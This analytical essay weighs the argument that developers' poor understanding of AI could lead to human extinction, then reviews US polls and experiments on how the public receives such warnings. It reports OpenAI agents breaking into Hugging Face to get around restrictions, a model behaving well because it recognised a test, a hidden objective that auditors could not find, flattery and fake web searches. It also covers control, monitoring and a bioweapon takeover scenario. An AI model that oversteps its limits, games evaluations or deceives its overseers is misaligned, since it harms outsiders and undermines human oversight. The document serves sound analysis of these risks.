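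An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts something new. If OpenAI is right about the goblins, a model trained without the Nerdy reward and the affected examples should rarely mention goblins. If it is right about the Hugging Face attack, agents should stay within their limits more often when training stops rewarding them for getting around restrictions. OpenAI was still making such changes to its training when it published its report in August 2026, so the report could not include a test of this second prediction.

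## The argument from poor understanding to extinction

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on the first stage of training AI models, initially at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In his resignation thread on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He asked other researchers whether they wanted to train such a system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In October he told a hearing in New York that developers do not understand what drives their models, according to 1news.az's *Former Anthropic employee speaks about the threat of extinction*, which cites a Russian news agency.

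Coxon offers poor understanding as a reason to fear extinction, but it takes several steps to get from one to the other. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers cannot specify what a model will pursue, or verify it once they have trained the model.
2. Tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations that the tests did not cover.
3. AI systems will come to exceed human abilities.
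4. A system that capable, with the wrong aims, could kill everyone and would do so.

Training experiments, audits, forecasts and incidents provide evidence about the first two premises. The other two concern systems that nobody has built, so they need other evidence, such as trends in AI progress or research on pandemics and nuclear war.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the first premise a probability of 90%, the second 90%, the third 50% and the fourth 25%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then about 10% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25). If new experiments proved the first two beyond doubt, the combined probability would rise only to 12.5%. If research on pandemics instead cut the fourth to 1%, the combined probability would fall to about 0.4%. Someone who already believes that developers understand their models poorly should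 therefore not become much more afraid when another developer admits it.

The best-known version of the argument appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so a system can end up with aims nobody chose. Amodei describes AI systems in almost the same words yet runs a company that builds them, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares must be about a later step in the argument.

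The list also has a gap, because a model's aims are not necessarily wrong when its developer cannot verify them. Parents cannot specify what their child will want at thirty, and very few children become murderers. A proponent can answer that children inherit human brains, while an optimiser may produce aims no person has ever had. The insecure-code experiment gives this answer some support, since nobody intended the resulting models to recommend enslaving humanity. But most models in ordinary use do not behave like that, so the experiment shows that training can produce bad aims by accident, but not that it usually does.

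### The first two premises

The first premise is well supported if it means that developers cannot completely specify a model's aims. OpenAI did not intend its models to pretend to search the web, mention goblins constantly or attack another company. Methods for checking a model's aims are also poor. When researchers gave a version of Claude a hidden objective, AI investigators without access to the training data found it in at most 15% of attempts, even when they used natural language autoencoders.

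It would be false to claim, more strongly, that developers have hardly any influence over what their models do. OpenAI's models follow most of its rules in the great majority of conversations. But good behaviour does not prove good aims, because a model may behave well for the wrong reason. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

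People at the leading companies accept much of this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government* (2026) quotes his post and one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki's statement is a reason to slow down, but he does not predict extinction in it.

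Hubinger also described the danger from current models as "small", according to *DI tyrėjas*, a Lithuanian report on diena.lt. He fears future systems. He could be right about how little Anthropic understands today and still be wrong about extinction if such systems never arrive, or if researchers learn to align them first.

The second premise is true almost by definition, because a test cannot reveal a failure that it never triggers. Tests of aircraft and medicines have the same limit, but people still use these products because engineers and doctors can usually estimate how often the remaining failures will occur. AI developers can sometimes make such estimates for faults they have already named, but not for faults nobody has thought of. A model may also recognise a test, and a more capable model might recognise more tests, so this premise could become more important as systems improve.

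But the claim that tests cannot rule out a disaster is weak, because it is true whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a billion. The first two premises give no indication of which figure is closer.

### Whether AI will exceed human abilities

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and AI to pass human intelligence at some point along the way.

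The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that people are already near the limit of what is possible at some tasks because chance determines so much of the outcome. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

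The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It points out that forecasting has improved since the 1980s as researchers found better forecasters and better ways to combine their judgements. It also makes fun of the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare, saying that a jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, even though it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is.

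Alexander and AI Futures make the stronger case about the direction of progress. Human ability is not an obvious stopping point, and AI has already passed it in chess. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger as an objection to the speed of progress, since a system that needed the result of a drug trial would have to wait for it, however well it could reason.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the usual view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. He separates whether each of these will happen from how soon. Someone can therefore expect AI to exceed human abilities eventually and still reject an estimate that everyone may die by 2036.

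How fast AI will advance is very uncertain. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century. Superforecasters, the institute's most accurate general forecasters, gave 2047. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. A median of 2050 leaves room for a much earlier date, but anyone who accepts that median and fears extinction within ten years is assuming that AI will arrive earlier than is likely.

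The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that claims about superintelligence by 2030 have no basis. She says nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build one. Olle Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that, by the same standard, nobody could ever have predicted a new technology before knowing how to make it.

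The first premise also counts against Hattiangadi. Developers did not know which operations would let a language model plan a rhyme or add two numbers, yet training produced models that do both. Their ignorance of how superintelligence would work therefore does not guarantee that they will fail to build it.

An older objection to the argument is now weaker. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the argument against the record from 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that people could not correct. Seven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed nobody and OpenAI shut down the main model, so the finding about lethal misalignment still holds. But the attack makes it harder to maintain that current systems lack any capacity for strategy.

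### From wrong aims to killing everyone

A model that wrongly aims to flatter people has no obvious reason to kill anyone. The usual argument for a motive is that more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. In the standard example, a system whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill people, even without hating them, because they could switch it off or because it needed the materials they use.

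The Hugging Face attack is a real but mild example. The agents broke into the company's systems because that seemed useful for an unrelated task, not out of hostility. This is evidence that AI agents can harm outsiders in pursuit of a trivial goal, but it falls far short of showing that they would kill people for one.

It would also be very difficult to kill everyone. A disaster that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave about 80 million alive. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that they could not rule out extinction, but that all three routes require human action and anyone who tried to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints. Vermeer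 calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

An AI system might pay people to help it or deceive them into helping, so the need for human action is only limited reassurance. The other constraints are a better reason to doubt that extinction would follow. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines, and keep killing after the survivors started to avoid each other.

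Proponents have tried to deal with this by describing specific scenarios. Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes one from the AI Futures Project in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then activates the weapons with a chemical spray, and drones hunt down the survivors. This sequence of events is possible, but each extra detail makes it less likely. A proponent can reply that a superintelligence would need only one successful route, perhaps one that no human has thought of. That may be true, but nobody can test it, which is Vermeer's complaint.

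Some of the most alarming warnings stop short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. "Most people could die," he warned, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Semafor's headline presents this as support for a warning of extinction. Someone who thinks billions of people could die has strong reason to act, even if they don't believe the last and hardest part of the fourth premise.

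### Individual estimates

Many people assign a probability to the whole argument, often called p(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) traces its sudden prominence to Hubinger's post, in which Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

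Neel Nanda's estimate is of particular interest because he studies interpretability at Google DeepMind and knows first-hand how far researchers can explain a model's internal computation. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he gave the estimate in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, and called the risk "ridiculously high".

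Group forecasts vary even more. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts a 2023 estimate from nine expert forecasters with that of a larger study that included 89 superforecasters. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
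|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | PJ Media |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or events such as war | Within a year | Wennerberg |
| Nine expert forecasters | 30.5% | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | The Irish Times |
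| Study with 89 superforecasters | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | The Irish Times |
| Same study | 2.1% | An AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | The Irish Times |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | Under 0.5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2030 | Harford |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | Under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 | Harford |

Not all of these numbers describe the same event. Shlegeris gave a higher figure than Hubinger and a much shorter deadline, but his figure also covers a major war that most people survive. Hubinger and the superforecasters estimated the same event, and his figure for the next ten years is at least 26 times theirs for the rest of the century.

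Philip Ball objects to trusting the people who build the technology. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists have hardly questioned what Coxon and Hubinger know. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) says he thinks Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

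How much weight an insider deserves depends on the premise. Nanda is an expert on whether researchers can verify what a model is doing. But neither he nor Hubinger is known for work on how pathogens spread or how governments would respond to a rogue system, and their estimates also depend on those questions. Superforecasters have a similar problem, because skill at predicting elections does not make someone an expert on neural networks.

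### Surveys of experts

A survey can reduce the influence of a few outspoken people. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest one on this subject, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. According to the summary in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), their median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%, meaning that half of them gave that figure or a higher one.

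Other answers in the survey are a reason not to take the figure too literally. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. If wording can change the answers this much on a question about the respondents' own field, it can probably change a small probability of extinction too.

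The result also depends on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of human control before 2100. Many people choose such work because they already think the risk is high. AI researchers may be biased the other way, since few people want to believe that their career endangers everyone.

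The study with 89 superforecasters was a tournament in which people exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another. Its estimate was 0.38%, but individual answers varied widely. Among the superforecasters and subject experts together, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in a passage quoted by The Irish Times that such differences suggest we can learn little about the world from the forecasts, although she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

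Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with clear answers that arrived soon enough to score. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score them. Harford explains that AIRO tries to address this by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as an AI failure that kills a thousand people. Researchers can check those forecasts to judge whether to trust the same forecasters on larger disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports another prediction that people will be able to check in part. Experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow.

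This approach works best if large disasters are like small ones but rarer. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would not fit this pattern, because there might be no small disasters to count.

Surveys can also ask how much risk people would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. The respondents included former senior officials and retired flag officers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. The result shows that many of these experts are worried, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone who put the risk at only 1% could give the same answer if they would tolerate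 no more than that.

### Whether anyone can justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think these estimates are too unreliable to guide public policy. In September 2026 they republished their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology, with a new introduction. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or offering a personal judgement.

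An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

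The second method works for asteroids. Astronomers understand orbits well enough to calculate the chance of a collision, even though no asteroid has ever caused human extinction. Researchers have no comparable theory of advanced AI. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict a model's loss, not its aims. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say can look more scientific than it is when expressed as a percentage.

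They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in their 2025 essay, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mainly about how events will unfold. AI Futures finds the distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and in one published exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Learning new facts, such as China's plans for Taiwan, could also resolve much of that uncertainty.

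AI Futures is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large difference. Nuclear weapons exist, two of them have destroyed cities, and historians can study crises that nearly led to war. A forecaster using that record still needs judgement, but much less than one who has to guess whether superintelligence is possible and what goals it would have.

AI Futures has a stronger reply about what to do under uncertainty. It points to early March 2020, when some commentators noticed that Covid cases were growing exponentially and others thought the worst outcomes too speculative. It argues that people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof, and that critics of extinction forecasts make a similar mistake by treating great uncertainty as safety.

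The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but AI Futures chose an alarm that turned out to be justified. It acknowledges that other alarms were not, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. People in March 2020 also had daily case counts and centuries of experience with epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a better reason than somebody's guess before it imposes heavy burdens on people who may reasonably disagree. They do not claim that the risk is zero.

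Multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by 8 billion lives gives an expected number of deaths that is only as reliable as the reasons for the guess. At 10%, the expected number is 800 million, and at 0.38% it is about 30 million. Both numbers seem to justify almost any precaution, but an invented 0.38% chance of an alien invasion killing everyone would also give about 30 million.

### Whether unpredictability counts against forecasts of doom

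If developers cannot predict what their models will do, a critic may ask how anyone can predict that a future model will kill everybody. Véliz makes a version of this point when she writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". The objection is serious for anyone nearly certain of extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, judging by the title of their book.

A defender of near-certainty can reply that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that forecasting requires detail, but the beginner's prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win and that only one of them can. With AI, nobody can verify whether the system's aims will conflict with ours.

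So unpredictability weakens confident forecasts of safety as much as confident forecasts of doom. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the leading companies in another of the Palisade videos as "racing each other, kind of blindfolded", and said it was anybody's guess whether the result would be cures for cancer or universal death. His objection to racing this way did not depend on knowing the probability of either outcome.

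Ignorance does not justify a middle figure either. Someone who knows nothing might divide the future into extinction and survival and give each 50%. If they divided survival into nine kinds of future and gave all ten outcomes equal probability, extinction would get 10%, so the figure depends on how they divide the possibilities.

People who do not want to rely on a number can argue about the burden of proof instead. Coxon writes that rushing to align superintelligence should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", which puts the burden on the companies. Similarly, a drug manufacturer must provide evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, and critics do not have to prove that it will kill people.

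Kapoor and Narayanan put more of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In a May 2026 essay, they argue that governments need an especially strong justification for measures that respond to anticipated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The essay is mainly about misuse, in which a criminal does harm with a company's product. The objection to restricting people who are not directly responsible is weaker when a developer's own system does the harm. For example, OpenAI was running its agents itself when they broke into Hugging Face, so there was no third party to blame.

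The burden on developers cannot be unlimited, though. Because of the second premise, no test could prove that a new model would never do anything catastrophic, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Some people want one, and Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Others could accept a more modest burden, under which a developer must show that it has looked for known dangers, can detect bad behaviour quickly and can stop it. A developer could show all this without estimating the chance of extinction. Poor understanding is a good argument for the modest burden, but the case for a ban depends much more on the third and fourth premises.

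### Correcting behaviour without explaining it

Developers often fix a fault before they understand it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o days before it published a detailed explanation. It also told its coding tool not to mention goblins, which suppressed the habit but left its cause in the model. Such fixes can be fragile. A change of format undid much of the correction that researchers had made to the web agent.

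Narayanan and Kapoor base their approach to safety on this kind of correction. They recommend auditing systems before and after release, monitoring them for unexpected behaviour, and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. They compare the problem to phishing, in which criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. The best defences against phishing are filters, safer browsers and training for users, rather than email programs that cannot write dishonest messages.

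The Hugging Face attack shows that such a system works only if staff act on its warnings. Two weeks beforehand, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, but the staff let the test continue. A complete account of the agents' activations might have made the danger clearer, but the staff already had enough information to pause the test. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better procedures can prevent harm without better explanations.

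AI Futures agrees that this kind of control is valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people. In its own scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it expects control to fail against a superintelligence. It compares this to computer security, where a good password will keep out an ordinary thief but not a determined national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies protect themselves partly by checking the loyalty of their own staff. AI Futures argues that developers similarly need to make sure that a superintelligence does not want to harm them.

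Developers can correct a system by trial and error only if they survive its errors. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because somebody noticed the problem, the old version was still available and the model did not resist. A hostile system that was better than people at planning and computer security might deprive its developers of all three advantages, and by then an explanation of its aims would be far more useful than a record of its mistakes. AI Futures accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stays weak. The two sides therefore disagree more about how capable AI will become than about whether correction can work without explanation. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement, records their agreement that AI will function mostly as a normal tool until a strong form of general intelligence appears.

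They also disagree about how much time there will be for corrections. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow the use of AI wherever mistakes are costly. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites Grok, the chatbot on X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

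Some protection does not depend on correcting the AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and that governments should invest in resilience to all kinds of disasters. They cite a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Better vaccines and earlier detection would make it harder for a terrorist or an AI system to kill large numbers of people with a pathogen. These measures would make the fourth premise less likely even if developers never learned to explain their models, but they would offer little protection against an unforeseen method of attack.

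## Surveys and experiments on how the public receives these claims

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over the four days ending 20 September 2026, and 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

People can follow that news without believing that AI could kill everyone. Those who do believe it may still worry more about the rent, and concerns about jobs or privacy may lead people who think it is nonsense to want strict rules for AI. Whether companies understand and control what they build is a separate question. Polls and headlines often blur these issues, so the exact poll question matters a great deal. All the polls discussed here took place in the United States.

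### How many people think AI could cause extinction

Pollsters have asked about extinction in at least four ways in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people are about it (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Politico survey, covered in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), asked how large the risk is. A poll by the magazine The Argument, presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), asked whether extinction is likely. YouGov asked about extinction caused by any technology, without singling out AI.

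| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | February–March | 2,177 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
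| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The highest and lowest of these figures could easily come from the same people. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire while thinking it unlikely, because a fire would be so bad. Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, since it asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival.

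The 63% in the Politico survey combines three quite different views: 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% see a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded the total up to about two-thirds.

People's answers also do not always fit the argument that worried researchers make. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Coxon and Yudkowsky fear AI that is far more capable than people, but many of those who share their conclusion apparently do not expect such AI to exist. AI could still destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, for example by helping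 to start a nuclear war.

### How extinction ranks among people's worries

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters don't care. Some may think extinction is likely but a long way off, or that politicians can't do anything about it. The figures also imply that only about a third of the voters who did name AI thought extinction likely. Rounding makes that estimate rough, but it suggests that many of the people who care most about AI as a political issue are concerned with something other than extinction.

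Many people worry about AI's effect on work. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but said of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land."

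More people are also concerned about other everyday harms than about extinction. When YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. About half as many were concerned about the end of the human race.

When people think about AI harming humanity, more of them worry about its users than about the AI itself. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, ranks the two concerns in the same order. Developers' poor understanding of their models is mainly a reason to fear AI that acts on its own, since a criminal could use even a perfectly understood model to attack a hospital.

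### What people want governments to do

Far more people want the government to act than think extinction is likely. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers.

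In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. YouGov (2026) found in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April that 48% wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% wanted somewhat more and 4% wanted less. Many of these people must have reasons other than the extinction claim for supporting regulation, so their support is a poor measure of how many accept that claim.

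Support for a halt depends on what other options a poll offers. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The wording differed in other ways, but many people who choose a pause over carrying on may want something in between. According to CBS News, very few people want to stop AI completely, partly because most think the country needs it to compete with China.

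People are less sure who should oversee AI. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from regulating AI, 31% supported the idea, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress.

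Campaign groups also commission polls, and their questions often make caution sound more attractive. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a 2024 example from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for slower AI development. Respondents could choose either "taking a careful controlled approach" by keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

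Reuters and Ipsos asked a plainer question in September 2026 and got a similar result. About 73% thought it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The institute's wording therefore may not have distorted its result much, though opinion could have changed in the two years between the polls. Both questions made people choose between two things that most of them probably want.

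### Whether people think companies control their systems

Pollsters often ask whether people trust AI companies, but rarely whether people think the companies understand their models. Trust is low. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

These answers mix doubts about competence with doubts about honesty. One person may think a company cannot control its model, and another may think it could but prefers to make money. The developers' admission might only confirm what the first person believed, but it would be news to the second.

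University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) is somewhat closer to the subject. In it, 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable unintended ones. These answers don't show whether respondents think developers can predict how their systems behave, because an unintended outcome could be unemployment caused by a model that works exactly as its developer expected.

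The Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaign group, tested what people know about AI's abilities. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to stop people shutting it down. The institute decided which answers were correct, and AI's behaviour in a laboratory test can be interpreted in more than one way. Still, the result suggests that many people hold opinions about control without knowing much of the evidence.

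Questions about trust are sensitive to wording as well. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters that the campaign group Demand Progress published in December 2025. In it, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Yet in the Fox News survey the same month, the technology industry was the most popular choice to oversee AI. The two results are compatible, since someone can think companies neglect safety and still prefer them to Congress.

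### Whether the events of summer 2026 changed opinion

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed, and found no sign of a rise in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55% in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% in September.

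Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. If the August and September samples were about the same size, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll on 18–21 September, describes a faster rise in concern. It also reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

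Opinion had already become more negative before the summer. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered the Gallup results in July, well before Coxon resigned.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction, asking how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% in November 2023, among 1,989 adults, and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. YouGov reported that the share was rising again by June 2025.

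The later rise has been uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Much else happened in those three years, including a change of president, so the figures cannot show how much the summer's incidents contributed.

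Differences between pollsters' results may not reflect changes in opinion. In May 2026, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC put the figure at 64% in the poll published in October, but the two organisations recruit people differently. A Fox News poll in January had found 59%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) may eventually provide a better test. It asked some of the same questions in February–March and June–July, and finished its interviews on 19 July, the day before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Another round would show how answers changed afterwards, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings.

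### Experiments with warnings

An experiment can show how a warning about AI affects people. Researchers decide at random who sees the warning, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to it. A poll cannot show this effect, because people who follow AI news may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Critics have long suspected that claims about AI causing extinction distract people from the harms it is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

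The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about present ones. Whatever they had read, people worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about catastrophic risks. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

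The result is credible partly because the researchers had no obvious wish to defend extinction claims. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, points out that Hoes herself called these claims "sci-fi doom". The experiments were also large enough that they would probably have detected a sizeable distraction effect.

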